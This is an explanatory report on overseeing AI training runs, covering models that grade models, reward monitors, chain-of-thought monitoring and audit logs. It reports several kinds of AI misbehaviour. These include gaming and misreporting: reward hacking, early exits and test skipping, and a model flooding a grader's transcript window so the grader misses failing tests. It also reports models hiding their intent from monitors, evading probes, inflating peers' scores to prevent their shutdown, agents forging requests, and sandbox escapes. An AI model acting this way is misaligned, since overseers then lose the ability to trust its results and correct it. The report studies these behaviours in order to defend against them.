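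For important reviews, METR recommended using several different language models and having people verify the results. In one such review, Opus 4.5 read the code of Anthropic's training tasks and scored each from 0 to 100 for whether it might encourage a model to seek power. No task scored above 18. The scan failed on 4% of the tasks, and people gave those a basic check. If Opus 4.5 had a blind spot about power-seeking, it would have missed the same kind of problem in every task it read.

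### Older and stronger Claude models as checkers

Anthropic again used Claude models to examine Claude Opus 4.8, which it released in May 2026. The model's *System Card* (2026) describes tools based on Opus 4.7 that summarised several hundred thousand training transcripts and rated each summary for worrying behaviour. Researchers then read some of the summaries and transcripts.

The tools detected Opus 4.8 reasoning about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task's purpose in roughly 0.1% of training episodes. This is a good argument for automated review, because a person who read 300 random transcripts would most likely have found no such case.

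Anthropic also asked a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, to compare a draft of its alignment assessment with the company's internal discussions. Mythos Preview judged the draft broadly accurate but pointed out that no test specifically measured whether Opus 4.8 was gaming its training. Anthropic agreed and published the criticism.

The exercise almost failed because Mythos Preview had reviewed the assessment of Opus 4.7 in the same way and could find that earlier review in Anthropic's internal messages. Unless staff told it to avoid such material, it wrote a very similar review instead of starting afresh.

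A model can also mislead a grader that isn't cooperating with it. During internal use of Opus 4.8, a grader read the last 400 kilobytes of the transcript and kept sending the model back to work because tests were failing. Opus 4.8 opened the script behind these messages and decided that the grader was wrong. Anthropic quotes its plan to stop writing the word "failed" and produce enough passing results to push the old failures out of the part of the transcript the grader read. The grader could have avoided this by running the tests itself.

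### Checks that miss the same faults

An older model could make the repairs instead of the model under test, and access rules, which a later section covers, could enforce this. But two Claude models share much of their training, so they may overlook the same faults without colluding, whereas Leeson needed other people's help or silence.

Suppose that each of two checks misses a fraction *p* of faults, and that their misses have a correlation of *ρ*. The share of faults that both miss is

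p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If each check misses 10% of faults and their misses are independent, *ρ* is 0 and 1% of faults get past both. If *ρ* is 0.5, the share that gets past both is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%, which is 55 out of 1,000 faults instead of 10.

| Second check, added to a first that misses 10% | Misses alone | Correlation with the first | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent and equally good | 10% | 0 | 1% |
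| Independent but much worse | 30% | 0 | 3% |
| Similar model | 10% | 0.5 | 5.5% |
| Exact copy | 10% | 1 | 10% |

A developer would therefore do better to add the independent check that misses 30% of faults than the similar model that misses only 10%. A developer who tests each check separately will probably choose the similar model instead.

Using agreement between the checks to judge their reliability makes the problem worse. On faulty work, the two independent checks that each miss 10% of faults give the same verdict 82% of the time, while the two similar models do so 91% of the time. The similar pair therefore looks more reliable, even though it lets through more than five times as many faults.

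Shashwat Goel and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of similarity in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They asked how much more often two models agree than their accuracy alone would predict. In a simplified version of their measure, two models that each answer 80% of four-choice questions correctly should agree on about 65.3% of them if their errors are independent. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is

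(0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) ≈ 0.42

where 0 means independent errors and 1 means complete agreement. Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after accounting for how good those models were. They also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

Choosing a judge from another company may therefore help less than it seems. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Errors were also highly correlated among the larger, more accurate models, even across companies. Both studies tested older models, mostly on multiple-choice questions, so neither gives a value of *ρ* for today's models reading transcripts. Their results still make it unsafe to assume that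 *ρ* is zero.

The evidence on favouritism, a separate problem, is more reassuring. When Anthropic told models that they were grading their own work, Sonnet 4.5 modestly favoured it on ambiguous questions, while Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 showed effectively no preference. But a model can pass this test and still share the blind spots of the model it grades. Goel's results suggest that it can also prefer work resembling its own without knowing who wrote it.

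A grader might also protect another model on purpose. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Yujin Potter and colleagues (2026) staged scenarios in which a poor evaluation would lead to another model's shutdown, and some models inflated the other model's score. Anthropic ran several small tests of whether a Claude monitor would overlook misconduct by another copy of itself, and saw nothing concerning. However, Opus 4.5 did most of the grading in those tests, and METR doubted that such artificial scenarios were very informative. Ordinary grading seldom involves an open threat of shutdown, so Potter's results show that models can protect each other this way but not how often graders do.

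### How much of the work AI already does

In the survey about Opus 4.6, Anthropic's employees estimated their productivity gains at 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. People are poor judges of their own productivity, so these figures are rough. Anthropic also reports that a Claude model reviewing its staff's use of coding agents was flagging about 10,000 items a week, and that a second Claude model then removed common false alarms. At five minutes per item, checking the unfiltered list by hand would take about 21 full-time employees.

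The reviewing model checks only some of the agents' code edits and commands. For more than 90% of employees, it checks at least 10% of them, each time also reading what the agent did earlier in the session. METR recommended raising the share checked to nearly 100%. People could hardly read all the extra alerts, so this would probably leave even more of the checking to models.

Anthropic's staff also increasingly let coding agents work on their own, and only some of these agents run in sandboxes. People who don't follow the work as it happens are less likely to notice when the model checking it is wrong.

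Anthropic would doubt the conclusions of its own risk report if models came to do nearly all the important work in a critical area of safety or security research and no human expert routinely reviewed that work closely enough to spot serious problems. Whether a team has reached that point depends on how carefully its members still read the work. That care is hard to measure and is likely to be the first thing to decline when a release is late.

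## Keeping the monitor separate from the reward

A developer whose monitor can detect cheating may want to lower the reward of every run it flags. The monitor would then both report on the model's behavior and help determine its score, which accountants would call incompatible duties. Training strengthens whatever behavior earns reward, so it could teach the model either to work honestly or to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

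Suppose honest work passes a hard task 20% of the time and cheating always passes. A flagged run scores 0, and the monitor never flags honest work:

| What the model does | Share flagged | Average reward, monitor left out | Average reward, monitor included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Cheats openly | 95% | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Cheats in disguise | 10% | 1.00 | 0.90 |

When the monitor is included in the reward, open cheating earns less than honest work, so the penalty helps at first. But disguised cheating earns the most, and once the model has produced it by chance a few times, training makes it more common. If half of all runs are open cheats at the start, the monitor flags about 48% of runs. If every run ends up as a disguised cheat, it flags 10%, so the developer sees far fewer flags even though cheating has doubled.

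A model in training can find a gap in its monitor by trial and error, as the penalised agent in REALab did with the tampering detector, because it makes thousands of attempts and loses only a little reward each time it is caught. Companies routinely punish employees for what an audit finds, and the threat deters some fraud, but an employee who wants to evade an audit has to learn how it works, as Kerviel did in the middle office, and risks dismissal along the way.

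### Penalising a model's written reasoning

Many monitors read the *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, measured how much this helps. They had GPT-4o, a weaker model, monitor what was then OpenAI's most advanced model while it trained on coding tasks. The stronger model found two cheats that worked almost everywhere. It could end the program before all the tests had run, or raise an error that made the tests skip. A simple text search finds both, so the researchers could count what each monitor had missed:

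| What the monitor read | Early exits caught | Skipped tests caught | Both cheats together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Actions, outputs and chain of thought | 93% | 97% | 95% |

The reasoning helped so much because the model often stated its intentions outright. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), a summary of the work, quotes the phrase "Let's hack". Staff used the flags to find and fix the bugs, which ended both cheats. But these cheats were crude, and nobody could measure how many subtler ones both monitors missed.

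The researchers then made a monitor part of the reward. They used a less advanced model and left the test files editable, but told the model not to edit them. A run counted as cheating if it passed with the model's edits to those files but failed once the researchers undid them. They rewarded one copy of the model only for passing the tests, and another for passing them without setting off a GPT-4o monitor that read its chain of thought.

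The copy without the penalty cheated more and more, but it wrote openly about what it was doing, and by the middle of training the monitor caught nearly every case. The penalised copy cheated less and solved more tasks honestly. But it still cheated at a substantial rate, and the monitor caught almost none of it. In one run, the penalised copy wrote about possible causes of a bug and which functions to check, then edited the test to make it pass.

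Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor that also read the edits would have caught such a simple cheat. The near-zero detection rate therefore shows how the penalty affected the reasoning, not how much a fuller monitor would miss. Still, losing the reasoning as evidence is a serious loss for a developer, because a monitor that saw only actions had missed 40% of the instances of the two crude cheats in the larger model's training.

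The team also tried using the monitor only after training, to reject flagged solutions. Midway through its training, the unpenalised copy often failed to produce an acceptable solution in 32 attempts. This is inconvenient, but the developer learns that something is wrong. The penalised copy could always get a solution accepted.

Early in training, the penalty had brought only benefits. But developers would struggle to stop applying it before the model learns to hide its intentions, because they usually lack an independent way to count cheats. The researchers could see when the hiding began only because they had one. OpenAI recommended against putting strong pressure on chains of thought.

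### Graders that saw the reasoning by mistake

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, describes chain-of-thought monitoring as promising but imperfect and possibly fragile. OpenAI aims to avoid strong training pressure on the chain of thought, and Anthropic says that, with some exceptions, it does not train against monitors that read it. Both companies nevertheless accidentally exposed chains of thought to the reward.

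In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its graders had been able to read the chain of thought during the training of released models. These graders were language models that read a run and scored it. If such a grader lowers the score because the reasoning mentions cheating, it applies a weak form of the penalty in Baker's experiment. OpenAI found the error by building a system that automatically detects such access and scanning its earlier training runs.

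OpenAI showed a draft of its findings to Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might be misaligned. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* cites OpenAI's figure that the affected grader scored 1.5% of runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The error also affected GPT-5.4 Instant.

Anthropic had already reported a technical error that gave reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. These episodes involved operating a computer through its screen, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know how much the error changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thinks it may have affected the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason without revealing its thinking.

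OpenAI made two arguments that its own error had done little harm. It compared scores from graders with and without access to the reasoning, and found no easily measurable difference. It also tracked a score for how well a monitor can detect a model's behaviour, which stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on that score, but it did not repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

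Redwood Research mostly agreed, and said the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about the affected models. Its remaining concern is about effects too small for OpenAI's comparison to detect. The comparison found that a grader that could read the reasoning and one that couldn't agreed about as often as two graders that couldn't read it and had slightly different instructions. If the different instructions alone make graders disagree 3% of the time, the comparison could easily miss a 1% effect from reading the reasoning.

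Redwood describes a hypothetical model that mentions wanting power in 0.1% of the affected runs, and a grader that lowers the score only when it does. With 1.5% of runs affected, this would happen in about 15 runs per million. (Redwood's post gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) Training might teach the model to stop mentioning its goals without otherwise changing its reasoning, so the monitorability score would not change. A monitor would probably still catch the model if it tried to do something harmful, but the developer would have lost a rare sign of its dangerous aims.

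Modern training runs are so large that even fifteen runs per million could total more than the training in most published experiments on this problem. OpenAI responded with experiments in which pressure on the chain of thought did not noticeably change several of the chain of thought's properties. All but one of these experiments applied that pressure to more samples than the training of any affected model had. Redwood found this compelling for the properties OpenAI tested, but rare admissions of bad aims might disappear at a different rate. Redwood guessed that there was a 3% chance the error had suppressed such admissions. It also said that OpenAI's post would not convince a reader who suspected the company of cherry-picking evidence.

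Nobody appears to have acted in bad faith in either case. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* speculates that many groups at Anthropic were building training tasks in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking them all. Anthropic had also found an earlier, separate error in the training of Opus 4.6, which exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of episodes.

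Redwood suggests reading 100 random examples of what the graders receive. A sample of that size would miss an error affecting 8% of episodes only about once in 4,000 tries, but it would have at most a 1% chance of catching the smaller error. A more thorough method is to change only the chain of thought in many stored runs and see whether the reward changes. Redwood estimates that a fairly reliable process would have taken one person a couple of weeks to set up.

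### The cost of leaving the monitor out

Keeping a monitor entirely out of training also has a drawback, because training can go on rewarding the cheats the monitor reports. MacDiarmid's experiments suggest that such cheating can lead to sabotage. If a developer lets the cheating continue in order to protect the monitor, its reports may be accurate while the model's behavior gets worse.

One solution is to repair the task instead of penalising the model. Anthropic does not train directly against the monitors it uses in reinforcement learning. When a monitor detects cheating, staff look for the cause, such as a faulty reward, and fix it. For subtler problems, they build a small fixed test that recreates the problem, then develop training data that differs from both the test and the cases the monitor found. Because they don't train directly against the monitor, they can still use it to check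 whether the fix worked.

Anthropic also tested how well its monitoring would withstand a model trying to evade it. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview transcripts containing cheats that the monitor reliably caught and asked for versions that looked more innocent. After one attempt, the monitor still caught every cheat often enough to rate it as a severe problem. When Mythos Preview could make up to 50 edits and read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the cheats fell below that level. A model in training would not see the monitor's reasoning, but it would get far more than 50 attempts.

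Repairs don't remove the pressure completely. Baker and colleagues point out that staff repair only the flaws the monitor helps them find, so training can continue to strengthen cheats the monitor misses. They had found no evidence that this was happening, and the pressure should be much weaker than that from a direct penalty. Training may also reinforce a cheat thousands of times before a repair is ready.

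A developer can also remove flagged runs from training instead of penalizing them. In the first section's example, three honest failures scored 0 and one run that edited the test scored 1. A penalty that changes the 1 to −1 gives the cheat a value of −1.73 and each honest failure +0.58, so the model learns to avoid that cheat. Removing the cheat leaves three equal scores, from which the model learns nothing. If the monitor misses the cheat, it has a value of +1.73 under both methods. Removal therefore gives the model less information about what the monitor catches, but it also discourages cheating less.

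### A test function the model could replace

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) compared ways of using a monitor in training. They gave a small open model programming problems and scored its answers by calling a function named run_tests(). The model could define its own function with the same name, which replaced the real one and let any answer pass. They did not tell the model about this loophole.

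The monitor was either a *judge*, a larger language model that read the answers, or a *probe*, a small classifier that read the trained model's internal activity. With either monitor, a simple penalty did not stop most runs from learning to cheat. It also left the model worse at programming than training without the loophole did.

The researchers then simulated monitors whose verdicts were correct except for random errors 10% or 30% of the time. These did at least as well as the real monitors, even when the real ones had been more accurate before training. The model cannot learn to exploit random errors, but if a monitor tends to miss a certain kind of answer, the model learns to write more answers of that kind.

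Whether cheating earns more than honest work depends on how often the judge catches it. Code that ran earned 0.5 points, and passing the tests earned another 3. If the judge catches 90% of cheats and each one caught loses 3 points, a cheat earns 3.5 − 2.7 = 0.8 points on average. An honest attempt earned about 1.25, allowing for failures and false alarms. If the model finds a style of cheating that the judge misses half the time, a cheat earns 2.0 points on average, which is more than an honest attempt.

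The judge did have such weaknesses. In training without a monitor, 5% of cheats had an explanation after the code, compared with 29% in training with the judge. The share that printed labelled test cases rose from 5% to 21%. The judge was more likely to miss cheats with either feature, but the correlations were tiny, so neither feature explains much of the evasion by itself.

Models first evaded the probe by writing cheats that it had been bad at recognising from the start. Later, their internal activity changed so that the probe gave lower scores to the same text. Training with the penalty was enough to produce this change, so a probe can become unreliable even if the model cannot deliberately edit its internal activity the way it edits its answers.

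Wong and colleagues also trained a probe on examples of this cheat from three earlier runs. The probe prevented cheating when they repeated those runs and suppressed it in seven new ones. In the new runs, however, the models' internal activity shifted away from this probe about as much as it had from the general-purpose one. A developer who saw only the low rate of cheating would not have known the probe was becoming less reliable.

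Across the experiments, stronger and more frequent penalties suppressed cheating more but also more often taught the model to evade the monitor. Including easier problems reduced cheating, probably because honest work then earned more reward. In two other settings, medical advice and short biographies, better-designed monitors sometimes brought cheating back down to its level before training. The model was small and wrote no chain of thought, so these results don't show how much pressure a large reasoning model could withstand. They do support using a second monitor that never affects training, because the monitor used in the reward cannot reliably show whether it still works.

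### Reasoning that models don't write down

A model's reasoning may not reveal its cheating even when the monitor is kept out of the reward. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained models with rewards that depended only on their answers but contradicted their instructions. In one task, the instructions set a word limit, but the model was rewarded for exceeding it. In another, the model compared two answers that people had liked equally, and earned more for preferring the one from Google's Gemini. In the third, it was rewarded for code that passed some tests but failed others.

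A monitor that read the instructions and the chain of thought flagged only 18% of the runs in which models followed the faulty reward. In the word-limit task, models reasoned about staying within the limit and then wrote up to three times as much. Nobody had penalised them for mentioning the reward, and they had apparently learned to earn it without needing to reason about it.

This seems to conflict with Baker's experiment, in which the unpenalised model wrote openly about its cheating. Much of the difference probably comes from the tasks, since a model has to choose which test file to edit and how, but can write a long answer without planning to. Yan and Hewitt's monitor also had no access to the answers, and a word count would have caught every case in the first task.

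Yan and Hewitt's remedy uses a language model to compare runs that earned different rewards and describe what the reward seems to favour. They add this description to the instructions during training, and the trained model then discusses it in its reasoning. Monitorability rose by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) also tries to make reasoning more informative through training, but without feedback from a monitor, so that the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade. The paper acknowledges that no training objective can guarantee this.

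Models are also getting better at solving problems without writing their reasoning down. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented models' lack of control over their written reasoning as reassuring. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* was less optimistic. Wang and colleagues found that models could do more reasoning without writing it out when initial training had made them better at predicting text, or when their design was changed in certain ways. Reinforcement learning and training on other models' output could increase models' control over their written reasoning. The researchers call their measures of unwritten reasoning and control imperfect, but expect more capable models to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

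The UK's AI Security Institute reached a similar conclusion from its pre-release tests of models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. The best earlier model had managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute did not measure how often models do this without instructions.

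If the chain of thought becomes less informative, monitors will have to rely more on a model's actions. The institute tested such a monitor by telling models to escape from simulated sandboxes. According to 凤凰网科技, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped the weakest sandbox without raising an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with below 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so if it refused equally often in every sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs in the weakest one. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

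## How the duties in a training run could be divided

Keeping a monitor out of the reward separates two of the duties in a training run and leaves at least six others to divide. Suppose a company trains a coding model for 20 days on 10,000 programming tasks. The model attempts each task 100 times, for a total of a million episodes, or 50,000 a day. A training team of 30 people runs the project, and an evaluation team of five reports to a different executive. Developers have documented some of the arrangements this company could use, and researchers have proposed others. The rest are inferred from the earlier cases.

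### Eight duties and six parties

In the table, "does" means that a party carries out the duty, and "helps" means that it may do part of the work if somebody else checks that part. A cross means that the party should not hold the duty. The overall allocation is an inference, though developers already follow parts of it.

| Duty | Model in training | Its copies | Other models | Training team | Evaluation team | Outsiders | Reason for the crosses |
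|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing tasks | ✗ | ✗ | Help | Does | – | Help | The model could set tasks it already knows how to pass |
| Running the model | ✗ | ✗ | Help | Does | – | – | The model could widen its own permissions |
| Storing transcripts | ✗ | ✗ | – | ✗ | Does | Help | The model could erase its cheating, and the team could lose embarrassing runs |
| Computing reward | ✗ | ✗ | Help | Does | Helps | – | The model could give itself a pass |
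| Monitoring | ✗ | ✗ | Help | ✗ | Does | Help | The model could overlook its own cheating, and the team could train against the monitor |
| Holding back tests | ✗ | ✗ | – | ✗ | Does | Help | The model could learn the answers, and the team could tune the model to them |
| Approving changes | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | Does | Does | – | Models write many of the changes, so each one needs a person from both teams |
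| Deciding release | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | Can refuse | Help | The team wants its project to succeed, and nobody can hold a model responsible |

Senior executives usually make the final decision on release. The evaluation team's right to refuse a release offers little protection if the executive who wants it also sets the evaluators' pay, as chief executives often do for their finance chiefs.

The table excludes copies of the model because they are likely to miss the same faults, and because OpenAI's agents cooperated without needing a bribe. Other models can help, but models from one developer are not fully independent. Anthropic uses existing Claude models both to generate training data and to assess new models, so a fault the existing models share could enter the data and then go undetected in the assessment.

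### Setting up the run

Ten thousand tasks are too many to write by hand, so the company has other models build them. The Chinese developer DeepSeek already does this. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that runs about 3 million sandboxes a day and lets agents build the environments where other agents will train. The builders and the agents in training use separate accounts. DeepSeek deletes the builders' leftover files, which might contain answers, and an internal platform checks the quality of each environment. The company adds one precaution to DeepSeek's, which is this report's inference: its evaluation team uses a different developer's model to build another 500 tasks and never shows them to the training team.

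Each person and program then gets a separate account. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, which contains the rule on incompatible duties, also calls for *least privilege*, meaning that an account can do only what its job requires. The model's account can change files only inside its sandbox. The grader's account can read the model's work and the hidden tests, and can add a score but not change an earlier one. The training software's account can read scores and update the weights. Separate accounts also let investigators trace each action, which was harder at OpenAI because many workloads shared one credential.

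On DeepSeek's platform, no account can pass on permissions it does not hold, so an agent that starts helpers cannot give them more access than it has. DeepSeek runs its training software on trusted servers and the model's commands in sandboxes, with a gateway as the only permitted path between them.

DeepSeek's agents searched the platform's files for leftover answers and tried to forge requests from the software that controlled them. One agent, trying to get around a file restriction, damaged the file system and forced it to shut down. DeepSeek now restricts access to its logs and internal channels, even for agents with full administrator rights inside the sandbox, but Huang and colleagues concede that no single mechanism can prevent all such misbehaviour.

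### Recording and scoring outside the sandbox

The company records the model's actions from outside the sandbox. In *SAIL* (2026), a training system for scientific agents, every request to the model passes through a gateway that stores the text used in training, so that record does not depend on the agent's own software. The gateway can capture what the model wrote and was shown, but it cannot verify whether a command's reported result was true.

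*Avalon-M1* (2026), which trains groups of agents, trusts nothing inside the sandbox. It logs every command outside the sandbox and keeps the reference answers on another server. That server also checks whether an agent has altered the tools or files that affect grading, by fetching a list of them with the time each last changed and comparing it with a list made at the start. A check that ran inside the sandbox would depend on programs the agent could have replaced. Fingerprinting those programs would not help, because the program that computes the fingerprint is in the sandbox too.

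When the model finishes, a grader scores its work in a different container. *Sandman* (2026) describes a production training service that does this. The training software extracts the model's code changes but leaves out changes to the test settings, because an earlier agent had used a settings file to bypass the tests. The service then restores the official tests in a fresh container and runs them there. *sudo L7* (2026), a coding benchmark, also stops any programs the agent left running and takes the grade directly from the grader instead of from a file the agent could have changed. We can safely infer that these benchmark precautions would also suit training, since both kinds of grader score the same kind of work.

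*BenchShield* (2026) measured how well such barriers work. Moving the grader to a separate environment removed most of the available reward hacks in four of the seven categories studied, without needing a model as a judge. Easier measures were less effective. Making the task files read-only removed only about a third of the hacks in one category, because an agent could still alter installed packages or write through a running service. Blocking network access removed just 2%, but nearly all the hacks in this collection were local. Network access can matter much more, as it did when OpenAI's agents used a shared service to communicate and break out.

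Moving the grader out of the sandbox creates another risk, because the grader may have to run the model's code. *Avalon-M1* warns against running that code on a machine that every session shares and that also holds the reference answers. The company gives each grading job its own container, with no network access and only that task's tests.

Not every episode should go into training. *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026) separates invalid records from failed attempts, which a model can still learn from. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) excludes runs in which an audit has confirmed cheating. The company does both and logs a reason for each exclusion. The logging step is an inference from the repairs to Claude's tests, where anyone who could drop runs could have changed the result without editing a score.

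The evaluation team's monitors read the transcripts but do not affect the reward. If the training team wants to reward the model for clear reasoning, it has to use another judge. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) divided the work this way, training models with one judge and testing them with three other monitors.

### A log that shows a rewrite

The evaluation team keeps the transcripts and scores in an *append-only* log, where programs can add entries but cannot change existing ones. NIST lists several ways to protect such a log, including using storage that can physically be written only once, or putting the log on a separate machine with a different operating system so that a flaw in one system does not expose the other. Administrators should not manage the records of their own actions, so the training team's administrators have no control over this log.

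Any of these protections might fail, so each entry also carries a *hash*, a short code calculated from the entry and from the hash of the entry before it. A toy hash shows how this works. Multiply the previous code by 13, add the new score, divide by 97 and keep the remainder. The chain starts from 1, and somebody later changes the second score from 0 to 100:

| Run | Original score | Original code | Score after the change | Correct code after the change |
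|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 53 | 40 | 53 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 100 | 13 |
| 3 | 75 | 11 | 75 | 50 |

If the forger changes only the score, the second entry still carries the code 10, which no longer matches. If the forger corrects that code to 13, the third entry's code no longer matches. A forger with enough access could recalculate every later code so that the log is consistent again. To detect this, the evaluation team sends the latest code to an outsider every hour. The outsider has 11, but the forged log ends in 50, which reveals that the log was rewritten. The outsider does not need to see any transcripts.

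The toy hash is easy to defeat, since a score of 97 gives the same code as a score of 0. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which are designed to make such a match infeasible to find. The added delay is small. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) aims to add less than a millisecond per event, so an episode with 200 commands would take at most a fifth of a second longer.

*Agent Flight Recorder* does not try to guarantee that every event reaches the log, and Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that hashes cannot guarantee this. If an agent sends an email and leaves it out of its log, the log is identical to that of an agent that sent nothing. Zhao cites a test with 28 planted omissions and fabrications. A hash chain caught none of them when the agent's own software kept the log, while a log kept outside that software caught all 28.

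Zhao proposes having a second party also record important actions, then checking each record against the other. In the imagined run, the program that controls network access can keep the second record. *LEGO-RL* (2026) already puts its network limits in a separate program that the agent cannot modify. The transcript is incomplete if it lacks a download that appears in this program's log, and a result in the transcript is false if it reports a download that never crossed the network. The comparison would expose some of the false results that OpenAI's agents produced, but not false results from commands that never used the network.

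### A faulty grader on day nine

On the ninth day, the grader starts crashing on 2% of episodes. An engineer asks a coding model for a fix, and the model writes one that counts a crash as a pass. If the fix were deployed, it could produce as many as 1,000 false rewards a day.

The highest level of the Source track in SLSA, a standard for tracing how software was made, requires two trusted persons to agree to every change. SLSA defines a trusted person as a human, so a second person must review the model's fix if the engineer submits it, and two people must review it if the model submits it from its own account. The reviewers must approve the final version, so the model cannot revise the fix after the review.

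SLSA allows exceptions for "trusted robots", such as a program that updates software libraries, if no single party can influence the robot's code. A coding model does not fit this exception well, because one engineer can change what it writes by changing its instructions.

The company requires the two reviewers to come from different teams, because two members of the training team share a deadline. The standard does not require this. The company also runs the old and new graders on the same 2,000 stored episodes, which makes the review harder to skim. About 40 of these episodes crashed under the old grader, and the new one passes all of them. Both reviewers read those 40 episodes, see that some of the code doesn't work, and reject the fix. Reading 40 episodes is tedious but probably easier than finding the fault in an unfamiliar program. Comparing the graders works only if the stored episodes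 include the cases that the change affects.

Once the reviewers approve a corrected version, the log records its hash beside every score it produces. If that version is also faulty, the company can then find every episode it scored. *sudo L7* similarly checks its grader's hash against the published release. *NovaFabric* (2026) points out that software-signing frameworks of this kind are designed for a fixed sequence of steps. They suit building a grader better than an agent's run, which can branch unpredictably.

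SLSA also requires continuous enforcement. If somebody switches off the two-person rule for a night, the company can claim its protection only from the first change after the rule is switched back on.

### Rechecking a sample of the rewards

Because two people can approve a grader whose tests are wrong, the evaluation team recomputes a random sample of rewards using a second grading pipeline with different code and tests. The grader in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) can serve as a model for this pipeline. It recalculates the expected answers on hidden data outside the agent's sandbox, and it reports correctness and cheating separately because a run can reach the right answer by cheating. Using such a grader to check another one during training is an inference from Gujarat's back-checks.

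Let *f* be the share of rewards that are false, *d* the chance that a recheck catches a false one, and *n* the number of episodes in the sample. The chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − f × d)ⁿ

If 1% of rewards are false and every recheck is accurate, rechecking 300 randomly chosen episodes gives a chance of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, of finding at least one false reward. If a recheck catches only half of the false rewards, the chance falls to 78%.

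| False rewards | Share a recheck catches | Chance that 300 rechecks find at least one | Rechecks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | All | 95% | about 300 |
| 1% | Half | 78% | about 600 |
| 0.1% | All | 26% | about 3,000 |
| 0.1% | Half | 14% | about 6,000 |

The evaluation team rechecks 300 episodes a day, or 0.6% of the total. It samples daily because a model may start cheating late in the run. It chooses the episodes after the grader has scored them, so that nothing in the run can depend on which ones the team will check.

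If 1% of rewards are false, the model receives 500 false rewards a day, and accurately rechecking a sample finds about three of them. Rechecking therefore alerts the team to the problem but leaves nearly all the false rewards in the data, so the team has to trace the cause and then recheck every episode it could have affected. If training has already strengthened the cheating, the company may need to return to a copy of the weights saved before the cheating began.

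The 95% also depends on drawing episodes from the whole day. Rechecking all 100 attempts at each of three tasks would also cover 300 episodes and be more convenient, but if all the false rewards come from 1% of the tasks, the chance of picking one of those tasks is only 3%.

The rows for "half" assume that a recheck has a 50% chance of catching each false reward, so a larger sample makes up for the misses. If the second pipeline shares a fault with the first and always misses one kind of false reward, no sample is large enough to catch that kind.

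False alarms also limit how large the sample can be. Suppose the two pipelines disagree on 2% of honest episodes because some tests give different results from run to run. A day's sample then contains about six false alarms and the three real cases, and five people can easily investigate all of them. A sample of 3,000 would produce about 60 false alarms a day.

To catch rare cheating, the company needs to have every transcript reviewed. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, advice from NIST's centre for testing AI models, warns that spot checks may miss infrequent behaviour. CAISI combines verdicts from several AI reviewers, and it began by making them flag too much so that people could sort out the false alarms. It found that reviewers did better when they knew the intended solution. The evaluation team can supply this safely if the model being evaluated can't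 access the reviewers' files. AI reviewers can miss the same things, so the random rechecks are still useful for testing them.

### Held-back tests and the release

At the end of the run, the evaluation team tests the model on the 500 tasks it kept to itself. CAISI recommends hidden tests with different values from the ones an agent can see, because they catch programs that return memorised answers. *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026), in which AI agents improve other AI systems, runs its final test only once and gives the agents no feedback from it.

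Testing only once also keeps the training team from reporting luck as improvement. Suppose the team has 20 versions of the model, each with a 60% chance of passing any held-back task. On 500 tasks, the best of the 20 will score about 64% by luck. If the team could see all 20 scores and choose the highest, it would report four points of improvement that don't exist, without anyone cheating. The team should choose its version using other tests and submit only that one.

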